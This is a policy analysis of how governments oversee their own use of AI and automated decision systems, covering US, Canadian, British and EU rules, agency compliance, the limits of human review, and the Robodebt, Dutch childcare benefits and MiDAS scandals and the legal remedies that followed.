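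To oversee AI, such staff would also need to test the systems. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask in Lawfare whether AI could audit the government's systems without revealing sensitive information, and whether those systems could send updates directly to designated committees. A classified inventory would be simpler and would show staff which systems to examine. The June 2026 memorandum calls for reporting requirements in the new rules but does not require that the reports go to Congress.

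Delayed disclosure would help voters and later legislators, though not the people a system is harming now. It works best when a statute sets the date, because otherwise the executive can keep postponing it. Some figures don't need a long delay. For example, agencies already publish how often the FBI searches Section 702 data for information about Americans, although someone with a clearance still has to check that the software logs every search.

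## Rules that agencies apply to themselves, and human review

Civilian agencies work under published AI rules, which in most countries the executive wrote for its own departments. Each department usually decides which of its systems the rules cover, assesses those systems and chooses who reviews the assessments. The rules tend to rely mainly on having an official look at what the software recommends before anybody acts on it.

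### The American memorandums

OMB issued its first detailed rules for agencies' use of AI in March 2024, in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum distinguished AI that affects people's rights from AI that affects their safety. Agencies had until December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for both or stop using the systems that didn't comply. For AI that affects rights, they also had to look for discrimination, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them choose a human decision-maker instead.

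The 2025 replacement merged the categories into a single "high-impact" one, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains, and kept most of the practices. An agency now goes through these steps:

1. An official checks whether the use is on a list of 15 types that OMB presumes to be high-impact. The list includes forecasting crime, assessing visa applicants, deciding on benefits and screening job applicants.
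2. An official who thinks that a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can disagree. OMB can ask to see the explanation.
3. For a high-impact use, the agency must follow seven practices. It tests the system and assesses its impact before deployment, and monitors it afterwards. It also trains the operators, arranges human oversight, offers human review and appeals, and collects feedback from users and the public.
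4. The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.
5. If a system neither follows the practices nor has a waiver, the agency must stop using it.

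The 2025 memorandum dropped the duty to tell people that AI had contributed to a decision against them. They may still be able to appeal, but people are less likely to challenge the software if they don't know it was used.

Most of the protection depends on step 2, because a use is high-impact only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. OMB says a system can be high-impact even if a person oversees it, but a footnote adds that AI can play a part in a benefits decision, for example, without being a principal basis for it. Just Security's *The Nuts and Bolts of Enforcing AI Guardrails*, written about the 2024 version, compares this test to a New York City law on automated hiring. The law requires employers to audit software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and lets them decide whether theirs does. Cornell researchers checked 391 employers and found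 that fewer than 5% had posted an audit.

Federal hiring now raises the same problem. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the government's personnel office told agencies in August that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. That may be right if a tool summarises ten applications and the manager reads them all, but it is much less convincing if 2,000 people apply and the manager reads only the 50 that the software recommends.

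The chief AI officer also has conflicting duties. The memorandum directs the officer to promote AI and manage its risks, and a White House fact sheet says the officers should be "change agents and AI advocates", according to MeriTalk. Just Security points out that many of the first officers already ran their agency's computer systems, so they would be reviewing projects they had reason to want.

### Canada, Britain and the European Union

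Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers federal systems that either replace or assist an official's judgement in an administrative decision. An agency therefore cannot escape it by arguing that the software only helped. The agency completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which gives the system a score as a percentage of the possible risk points, and publishes the result. The score determines one of four levels:

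- Level I (up to 25%) is for decisions with little or no effect, which is brief and reversible.
- Level II (26% to 50%) is for moderate effects that are likely to be reversible.
- Level III (51% to 75%) is for high impacts that are hard to reverse.
- Level IV (above 75%) is for very high impacts that are irreversible.

The software may make the final decision at Levels I and II, but a person must make it at Levels III and IV. The department's most senior civil servant must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system.

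Britain mainly relies on disclosure. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. Each record has a short explanation in plain English of what the tool does and why, and a longer section on the data, the supplier, the risks and the role of human staff. The government made the records mandatory for central departments in 2024, but nobody has to approve a tool on the basis of its record. The records can still help journalists and claimants work out what to ask about.

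The EU's AI Act is legislation, so a minister cannot waive it. Public bodies that use a high-risk system must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, tell people when it helps make decisions about them and register their use of it in an EU database. The database has a non-public section for police and immigration uses. Before first using most high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator.

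The Act also limits when software can avoid the high-risk label on the grounds that it merely assists a human. A system that only does preparatory work can qualify, but not if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or finances. A tool that scores benefit claimants for fraud would usually be profiling them.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, policing and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their older systems comply. Each member state decides whether its regulators can fine public bodies.

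### One benefits system under two sets of rules

Suppose a ministry pays housing benefit to 200,000 families and buys a model that estimates how likely each family is to have been overpaid. Every month the ministry refers the 1,000 families with the highest scores to caseworkers, who may suspend payments while they ask for documents.

The Canadian questionnaire asks whether the people affected are vulnerable, how long the effects last, whether the ministry can reverse them, and whether the algorithm is secret or hard to explain. This system would score as high-risk on most of these questions. Suppose it receives 58% of the possible risk points, which puts it in Level III.

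The ministry also earns points for reducing the risks, for example by consulting experts, testing the data and offering appeals. If it earns at least 80% of these points, its risk score under the directive falls by 15%. Here the score drops from 58% to 49.3% (0.58 × 0.85), which is Level II. Because of the precautions the ministry has promised, a person no longer has to make the final decision.

In the United States, the system would be on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. An agency could still argue that the caseworker's investigation is the principal basis for a suspension, and that the score only decides whose file to open. The rules would then differ as follows:

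| | Canada, Level III | Canada, Level II | US, high-impact | US, not high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | A person must make it | Software may make it | The agency must arrange suitable human oversight | No rule specific to AI |
| Approval | The ministry's top civil servant | No special approval | An official signs to accept the risk | Written reasons for rejecting the label |
| Review by someone outside the project | An expert, with published results | An expert, with published results | A reviewer from the agency | None |
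| Telling the public | A notice that the system is in use | A notice that the system is in use | No specific notice to the families | No specific notice to the families |

Canada's rules are better at the lower end, because a ministry that gets its system rated one level lower still has several duties. An American agency that avoids the high-impact label escapes all seven practices, so it has far more to gain from judging its own system leniently. But the Canadian ministry also answers the questionnaire itself, and many of its answers are plans, so the score measures what the ministry says it will do.

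### Whether agencies comply

American agencies had a poor record of following rules on AI even before the 2024 memorandum. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, 2023) examined how far the government had carried out two executive orders and a statute on AI. It could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of 45 legal requirements. Nearly half of the agencies it examined had not published an inventory of their AI uses, including some that were plainly using machine learning. The paper relied on public information, so agencies may have met some requirements privately, except those that required publication.

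Agencies have also been slow to act on auditors' recommendations. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, the agencies had implemented four, and 16 agencies had implemented none, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026) reports that the SBA published none of the AI inventories due from 2021 to 2024.

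A better test came on 3 April 2026, the deadline for agencies to have the seven practices in place for high-impact uses or stop those uses. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The deadline probably made some agencies act, but a completed field does not show that the test behind it was any good. NASA said the proper safeguards were in place for its one high-impact use, but its own inventory showed that nobody had finished an independent review.

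Other agencies reclassified tools as not high-impact, including two office assistants at the Energy Department and a records management system at the Environmental Protection Agency. Both agencies may be correct, since these are general office tools. FedScoop found only one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the tool was not high-impact. An agency has little need for a waiver if it can decide that the rules do not apply. Waivers, which had worried critics of the 2024 memorandum, also have to be reported to OMB and expire unless the officer renews them.

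The Department of Homeland Security has more than 50 high-impact uses of AI and updated its AI inventory almost four months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several changes that are hard to defend. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a tool for identifying travellers without giving a reason, then erased the safeguards it had previously listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to "pilot", which can exempt it from the practices, although the department says the tool became operational in September 2025. In the same update, the department retired "Hurricane Score", which ICE had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond, but did not say whether OMB's rules played any part in the decision.

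The FBI had completed none of the required practices for the nine deployed high-impact uses it disclosed in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The bureau's chief AI officer later said that it had approved 139 uses, compared with the 50 in its public inventory, and that a review board tests each one. Outsiders have no way to check how careful the board's work is.

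Auditors have the same trouble when an agency keeps poor records. At the IRS, four of the five high-impact uses that inspectors examined had no documentation of data testing. Staff said they had done the checks, but FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that managers had not made recording them a priority. According to ExecutiveGov, the five models take data from a warehouse whose web page warns users not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions. An impact assessment should catch this kind of problem because it has to explain why the data suits the purpose.

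Even full compliance with OMB's guidance would leave gaps in privacy protection. GAO found that the guidance did not fully address eight of the ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

For national security systems, OMB's memorandum refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 efforts in that strategy were incomplete in April 2026, and the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts. GAO also surveyed officials from ten projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system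 continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the sample was small, since the Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Other countries have struggled too. The British parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that public bodies had published only 33 transparency records by January 2025, almost a year after the government announced that the records would be mandatory. In Canada, the researcher Joanna Redden compiled a list of about 300 automated tools in 2024, when agencies had published only about twenty impact assessments. Some of those tools do not make or support decisions about people, so fewer assessments are missing than the comparison suggests.

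### Putting a person in charge

Governments prescribe human review more often than any other safeguard for automated decisions. It is easy to write into a rule, and it seems to keep responsibility with someone who can use common sense, show mercy or refuse. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some state that officials may override the software, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

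Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often make the decision worse or less fair when they override it. The policies may also do harm, because a promise of human review can make a faulty system acceptable to the public. If something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can then blame the caseworker. This argument is strongest where reviewers have little time. If our ministry gives ten caseworkers one eight-hour day for its 1,000 files, each file gets less than five minutes.

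The experimental evidence on officials is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked Dutch participants to choose which of several teachers should lose their job. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's future performance, along with other information. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

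In two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow an algorithm's advice more than an expert's. They should have if they suffered from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. But this does not show that they examined the advice properly, because they may have trusted both too much to the same degree.

The second experiment also tested "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction from either the algorithm or the expert when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority. This is a serious problem for human review, because a reviewer with this tendency will correct the software's mistakes about some groups but let through its mistakes about others.

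A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in Dutch childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. This explanation is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, and nobody knows how long such alertness would last.

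### Reviewing a language model's work

Review is harder with a language model than with a fraud score, which is just a number, because the model gives reasons. Its summary of a case can be fluent and still contain an error or leave out an important fact.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this on 44 doctors in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others, even though all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

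Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar effect among 758 management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). On a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, about 84% of the consultants who worked without AI found the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4.

Neither experiment involved officials, and both used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, which helps overall but may make reviewers less careful. In an earlier experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of different quality. Recruiters with better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with weaker AI.

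FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* reports that the IRS is piloting a tool in which a language model would read a taxpayer's reply to a fraud query, summarise it, build the case and hand it to an employee to decide. An IRS official said that "making judgments" would always be left to people. But an employee who reads only the summary cannot notice that the model overlooked a receipt in the reply. The review will be much more useful if the employee has the time, and some reason, to read the original.

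### When review helps

The best case for human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Child welfare staff there answer calls about possible abuse and use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. For a while, the software miscalculated some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they knew things that the score did not reflect.

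*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. There are also reasons besides accuracy to have a human reviewer. A caseworker who is worse than the software at spotting overpayments may still be the only person who would refuse to run it on a list of the minister's critics.

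Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on software's wrong advice when it made them think first, for instance by asking for their own decision before showing its recommendation. People also liked these designs less. An agency that wants faster decisions will be tempted to drop them, since much of the time the software saves comes from caseworkers not having to work out the case themselves.

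Our ministry could test whether its caseworkers catch mistakes by slipping 50 files with known errors into the monthly queue. If they catch only ten, human review stops about a fifth of such errors, and the ministry should not describe it to a court or parliament as a reliable safeguard. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it, give evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get approval after a public review. OMB's memorandum requires agencies to train operators and arrange oversight, but does not specifically require them to measure how many errors the operators catch.

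### Who polices the rules

Within an American agency, the chief AI officer is responsible for compliance but usually has little money for it. According to Just Security, the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 budget request of $107 billion included $9.9 million for that office. OMB can ask agencies for their records and has influence over their budgets, but it also wants them to adopt AI faster. OMB declined to meet GAO's auditors for their 2025 review of federal AI requirements.

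Inspectors general are more independent, because they report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency, and they can see records that the public cannot. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65 of the 126 AI uses in the IRS's June 2025 inventory were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it, so outsiders depend on auditors to examine uses like these.

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including those at the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which reports more high-impact AI uses than any other agency. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. In September 2025 a federal judge held that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again.

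The dismissals did not stop audits of AI. The SBA's inspector general challenged the agency over its fraud pilot in September 2026, and the Treasury's tax inspectors published their findings on the IRS. But both audits were about classification and missing documents, problems that are more embarrassing for managers than for a president. An inspector who found that an agency was using AI against the president's opponents would now have good reason to fear being fired. The offices also had weaknesses before 2025. Just Security describes chronic staff shortages and a tendency to stick to narrow technical questions, and says that at least two of the offices had retaliated against whistleblowers.

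The removals of January 2025 weakened the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board more, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum. Two of the dismissed members sued, and a judge ruled in their favour in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. The board's staff could still finish existing work, such as a report on facial recognition at airports, but the board could not start new investigations or issue formal recommendations. It had held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism six months before the removals. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security also dismissed most of the staff of its civil rights office, which investigated complaints about the department.

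GAO works for Congress, so the president cannot weaken it in quite the same way, but agencies can refuse to cooperate. It spent 18 months examining how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had used data at six agencies. According to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026), four gave incomplete information, and the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage with the audit. DiMolfetta's *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate, and that GAO could not establish how much access the DOGE team had or whether the team followed security rules. GAO can sue for records, but its best-known attempt, over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, failed in 2002.

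The records may not exist. The National Archives and Records Administration explains in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Material that an agency relies on to make a decision may count as one, but the agency can sometimes destroy it as soon as it has served its purpose. An auditor who wants to know whether a caseworker read a family's file or simply accepted the software's summary may therefore find only the final decision.

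## Courts, inquiries and compensation after harm

When an agency's own reviewers fail to protect people, those people can still turn to a court, a parliament or a public inquiry. Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan each used an automated system that helped officials wrongly accuse at least tens of thousands of people of taking benefits they were not owed. All three systems were far simpler than frontier AI, but their failures are so well documented that these cases are still the best evidence of how quickly outsiders can stop a faulty government system.

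### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly across fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the government demanded repayment.

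The averaging was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped working and claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income was $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight. The system would count $500 of undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

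According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million. Some people killed themselves after receiving a demand for payment.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. After the scheme started, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly rejected averaging. Their decisions settled only the case in front of them, and the tribunal did not routinely publish them. The government also avoided appeals, which could have produced a published ruling from the tribunal's higher level. As a result, thousands of other people could go on receiving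 the same letter after a claimant won.

Robodebt had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that several oversight agencies also held inquiries without stopping the scheme. In 2019 a legal aid office took two claimants' cases to the Federal Court. The government cancelled the first woman's debt, which removed much of the point of her case. In November 2019 it conceded that the debt in the second case was invalid.

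The government promised to refund the money it had taken, and in 2021 it settled a class action for a further A$112 million. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). He called the scheme a massive failure but saw little evidence that officials had known it was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

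According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government gave over 958,000 documents to a royal commission, an inquiry with power to compel evidence. Beach says that many of the documents the commission made public had never been disclosed in the class action. They supported a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew of, or were recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of their actions and the harm. The claim did not go to trial because the government agreed to pay up to a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation.

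The court approved that settlement in June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for it, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Those who choose a fixed payment will get A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending mainly on whether the government had taken money from them. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects payments for individually assessed claims to start in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

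The commission uncovered much more than the original lawsuit had, but it came three months after an election had removed the government responsible, so the new government had less to lose from an investigation than its predecessor would have had. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended reforms including plain explanations of automated decisions, a clear way to seek review, and a body to audit such systems. The government accepted 56 recommendations, according to The Squiz's *Robodebt recommendations to be rolled out* (2023). It rejected a proposal to end the blanket exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information law, even though Cabinet had approved Robodebt on the basis of a misleading document.

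### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch child benefit scandal was only partly due to the algorithm that NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) blames. From 2013 the tax office used a statistical model to pick benefit applications for closer examination, and the model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then applied the law so severely that a parent who had made a small mistake could have to repay everything (DutchNews.nl, 2024). A more accurate model would have discriminated less, but the repayments would still have been unfair.

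The Dutch government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by the end of 2025, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). DutchNews.nl reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. The benefit demands may not have caused every removal.

A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began challenging the tax office on behalf of parents in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the office in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament then forced the disclosure of more facts. The courts contributed to the harm because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry later criticised judges, ministers and officials, and the government resigned in January 2021.

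Each recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government expects it to need up to €11.6 billion, according to the answers to parliament in Ministerie van Financiën's *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Only about a quarter of the money spent so far went on the main payments to parents. The operation also pays off debts, supports families and employs a large staff to assess claims.

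Compensation has been generous but slow. Courts had ordered the compensation office to decide cases by a set date 17,937 times, and it missed the deadline 14,083 times (79%). A court can rule against an agency and still be unable to make it hire enough people to comply. The office also initially failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom it later accepted as victims after a full assessment. The government aims to finish paying compensation by the end of 2027.

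### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire, sometimes to an account the person no longer used. Failing to answer within ten days could lead to a finding of fraud. The state could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

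In 2017 the agency published a review of its fraud findings. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, although the agency may have sent staff different kinds of cases. Even with staff involved, the error rate was very high.

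Claimants' lawyers noticed the pattern when clients brought them similar letters, and they sued in federal court in April 2015. Later that year, the agency stopped using software alone to make fraud findings, less than two years after it had started. It eventually refunded about $21 million.

Compensation took much longer. In a separate case, the state argued that claimants had sued too late and that, even if they hadn't, they could not get damages for a breach of the state constitution. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second, by four votes to three, in 2022. The state then settled for $20 million. A court approved the deal in 2024, ten years after the first people were wrongly accused through MiDAS.

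### Why the delay matters for AI

A modern AI system might not have made these mistakes. It could, for example, read a student's payslips instead of averaging her yearly income. But the faults in the old systems were unusually easy to prove. A Robodebt claimant could show the error with only her payslips and a calculator. Someone challenging a modern model that rates them as a likely fraudster may need an expert, access to the model and records of many other people's cases.

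Most of the delay in Australia and the Netherlands came after somebody had found the fault. Australian tribunal members had rejected averaging, and the Dutch ombudsman had published a report, but the agencies carried on. Better technology would not prevent this kind of delay, and it could increase the harm done in the meantime. When Australia automated its checks, the number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. At that weekly rate, an agency would send 2.6 million letters during a delay of two and a half years.

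### Two rulings on the technology itself

Lawyers can also challenge a system before it causes a scandal. In 2020, courts in the Netherlands and England ruled, for different reasons, against governments that used data analysis to pick out suspects.

The Dutch system SyRI combined tax, housing, benefits and other records from many public bodies to find people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. The government refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that fraudsters would change their behaviour to avoid detection. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they could not find that the law struck a fair balance between that aim and privacy, because it did not let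 anyone verify how the system chose people.

The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. But in 2024 Parliament passed another law that lets public bodies, and in some cases private ones, pool data to fight crime and fraud. Critics had nicknamed the proposal "Super SyRI".

In England, the campaigner Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police for scanning faces in public and comparing them with a watchlist. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three grounds:

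- The rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law".
- The force's data protection assessment was deficient, because it wrongly assumed that there was no such problem.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its legal duty to consider equality required.

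The judges did not find that the software was biased, and they rejected the argument that scanning Bridges had been disproportionate. South Wales Police could therefore comply by writing tighter rules and testing the software. It did so and resumed using live facial recognition in 2022. In 2025 the British government paid for more facial recognition vans and began consulting on a new legal framework.

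The Hague ruling was harder to comply with, because the government would have had to let outsiders examine a model it wanted to keep secret. The English ruling probably did more to improve a system that stayed in use, but it also made that system easier to defend in court. Neither ruling stopped the government concerned from pursuing the same aim by other means.

### What people need to challenge a decision

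Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, use the word "contestability" for the ability to challenge a decision effectively. Their recommendations and the cases above suggest that it has five requirements:

- **Notice:** People must know that the agency has made a decision and that software contributed to it. A message in an account nobody uses is not enough.
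- **Reasons:** The agency must explain the decision well enough for people to know what evidence would change it.
- **Records:** The agency must keep the data and the version of the software it used, so that somebody can reproduce the decision.
- **A forum:** People need a court, tribunal or official with the power to reverse the decision, and a realistic way to get there without much money.
- **A remedy:** The agency must undo the harm, pay for what it cannot undo, and correct the same mistake in other people's cases.

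Some Robodebt claimants challenged their debts at the tribunal, but a ruling in their favour did not require the agency to correct the same mistake for anyone else. The royal commission therefore recommended publishing important tribunal decisions and bringing them to the attention of senior officials.

Record-keeping may be the hardest requirement to meet with language models. Landau and colleagues say that the same inputs must produce the same outputs when somebody challenges a decision. A language model may answer differently each time, and its supplier may withdraw the version the agency used. Agencies would at least have to save the exact input and output and arrange to keep access to old versions.

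A 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes it easier for people to obtain reasons for automated decisions. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data, and that a mathematical formula was not enough. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer can see. The case concerned private companies, but the same data protection rules bind most public bodies in the EU. Separate rules cover police work.

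### Secrecy, standing and immunity

In the United States, trade secrecy can be a serious obstacle to challenging a decision made with software. Houston's school district used a company's secret software to rate teachers and could dismiss those with low scores. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the calculations. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, and the district settled by agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. Landau and colleagues recommend forbidding contractors in advance from using trade secrecy to block a challenge.

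People must also have standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the case. The challengers of secret surveillance in *Clapper* could not show this. Even people who have already been harmed may not be able to get an order about future conduct. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had put in a chokehold could not get an injunction against chokeholds because he could not show that officers would probably do it to him again. Dutch law let campaign groups challenge SyRI in the public interest without proving that it had picked out any particular person, a rule much better suited to systems that work in secret.

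Immunity can prevent compensation even when a plaintiff proves that the government broke the law. The US federal government is immune from damages unless Congress has agreed otherwise, and the main statute allowing claims for officials' negligence excludes claims over many policy choices. The Supreme Court has almost stopped allowing new kinds of constitutional damages claims against individual federal officials. People can sue state officials, but those officials are immune unless they violated a clearly established right, which can be hard to show when the technology is new. In 2019, a federal appeals court denied officials that immunity in the MiDAS litigation because their duty to give people notice and a hearing was already clear.

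### Why injunctions may come too late

An injunction is a court order to do something or, more often, to stop doing something. Judges can issue one within days in an emergency, but the plaintiff has to discover the problem, find a lawyer and usually show that money could not repair the harm later. Most people on benefits cannot go to court within weeks, as Anthropic could in its dispute with the Pentagon.

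Suppose an AI system reviews 100,000 benefit claims overnight and stops 5,000 payments. A judge who acts within a week can protect people the system has not reached yet and may order the agency to restore payments, but she cannot undo an arrest or give a family back the home it lost in the meantime. If the system makes only one round of decisions, her ruling may come too late to prevent any of them.

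In June 2025, the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect everyone affected by a policy instead of just the people suing. Lawyers can still bring a class action on behalf of a whole group, but a judge must first agree that the group's claims are similar enough. Similarity is easier to show when a system applied one faulty rule to everyone, as Robodebt did, than when a model weighed hundreds of facts differently in each case.

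In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose avoiding the delay by registering AI agents and having software check each action against legal rules as it happens. They are promoting their own design, and they list testing it as future work. The design also depends on the rules being right, and the Australian government had built its mistake about the law into its system.

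An older solution is to require a hearing before the agency acts. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments. Six years later, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. Judges now weigh what a person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the burden of better procedures. A system that acts before a hearing should fail that test if it is wrong as often as MiDAS was, but a court can apply the test only if somebody has measured the errors.

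### A right to damages

Legal scholars writing in Lawfare ask whether Congress should let people sue for damages when the federal government uses AI to violate their rights. Damages suits would help people for whom an injunction would come too late. They would also give lawyers a reason to take these cases and would make the government hand over documents.

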